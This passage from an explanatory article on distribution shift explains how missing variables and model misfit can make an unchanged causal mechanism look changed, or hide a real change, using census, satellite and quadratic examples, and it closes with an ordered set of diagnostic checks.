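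The census examples have the same explanation. Cai and colleagues had deliberately left out education, which affects employment and is higher in Maryland than in West Virginia. When they added it, accuracy in Maryland rose from 61% to 70%, matching the original accuracy in West Virginia. Liu and colleagues added a variable for English-speaking ability to their income model, and the performance drop from California to Puerto Rico shrank from 10.3 to 2.1 points. They suspect that missing features are a common reason for conditional shifts in tabular data.

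A model can also end up missing a cause because it discards information. Cai and colleagues studied DANN, a method that trains a neural network to produce features that look alike in the training and target data. On satellite images, the part of the accuracy loss attributed to a change in the relationship between the network's features and the label was −0.04 points for ordinary training and 5.29 points for DANN. Both networks used the same images and labels, but DANN's features, though more alike across the two datasets, had a less stable relationship to the label.

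Recording the suspected variable is the most direct way to tell a missing cause from a changed mechanism. If the difference between environments disappears once the variable is in the model, the mechanism probably didn't change. A proxy such as $X$ in the example may help, because its mean moves with the hidden cause. But Zuo and Wang prove that shifts in a hidden cause and in its proxy can have identical effects on the observed inputs.

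### A real change that misfit hides

So far, misfit has made an unchanged mechanism look different. It can also make two different mechanisms look the same. Keep $X$ centred at 0 and 2 with variance 0.5, and let the mechanisms be

$$Y = X + \tfrac{1}{2}X^2 + \varepsilon \qquad \text{and} \qquad Y = 2 - X + \tfrac{1}{2}X^2 + \varepsilon.$$

The linear coefficient has dropped from 1 to −1, but the second environment lies on a steeper part of its curve. This adds 2 to the average derivative, so the slope is $-1 + 2 = 1$. The best line is $0.25 + x$ in both environments, with a mean squared error of 0.625 in each.

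A linear version of ICP would accept $X$ as invariant. The line also has equal risks in both environments and a zero IRMv1 penalty, so V-REx and IRMv1 would leave it unchanged. Yet at $x = 1$, a small increase in $X$ raises $Y$ at a rate of 2 in the first environment and has no effect in the second. Weighting both environments so that their inputs are centred at 1 reveals the change, because the fitted slopes are then 2 and 0.

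Exact cancellation would be a coincidence, but partial cancellation can hide a change in a moderate sample. If the coefficient drops to −0.8 instead of −1, the fitted slopes are 1 and 1.2. With 200 observations per environment, a 5% test for equal slopes would detect the difference only about a quarter of the time. Analysts should therefore run the weighting test even when the unweighted coefficients agree.

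### An order for the checks

Since overlap limits everything else, it makes sense to begin with the inputs and leave the target aside at first:

1. Train a classifier to guess the environment from the inputs. If even a good one does no better than chance, the inputs have hardly shifted and misfit is an unlikely explanation. In the quadratic example, the best classifier is right 92% of the time, which leaves enough overlap to work with. Near 100%, the comparison would rest on extrapolation.
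2. Add curved terms and interactions within each environment, and see whether they predict the coefficients found in the others.
3. Compare the coefficients after weighting to the shared distribution, and again with a different common distribution.
4. Fit a flexible pooled model and test whether the environment still matters. If it does, look for an unrecorded cause before concluding that the mechanism changed.

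Comparing only the average inputs is a weaker way to start. *From Training to Deployment* (Vlontzos, Papanastasiou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a diagnostic that flags a feature as spurious if a trained model's sensitivity to it varies across environments. Because the diagnostic can also flag true causes when the causes themselves shift, the paper advises first checking that the means of the suspected causes are stable. That check would miss the shift in the earlier example with mechanism $x_1x_2^2$, where every mean and variance stayed the same while a change in correlation reversed the sign of a slope. A classifier that can use products of inputs would detect it.

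If the environments don't overlap, the remaining option is to collect data in which they do. In the light tunnel, this only requires turning the polarizers through the same range of angles in both environments. For the fertility data, an analyst would have to look for countries or years in which, say, child mortality in Africa was as low as it was in Europe at some other time.
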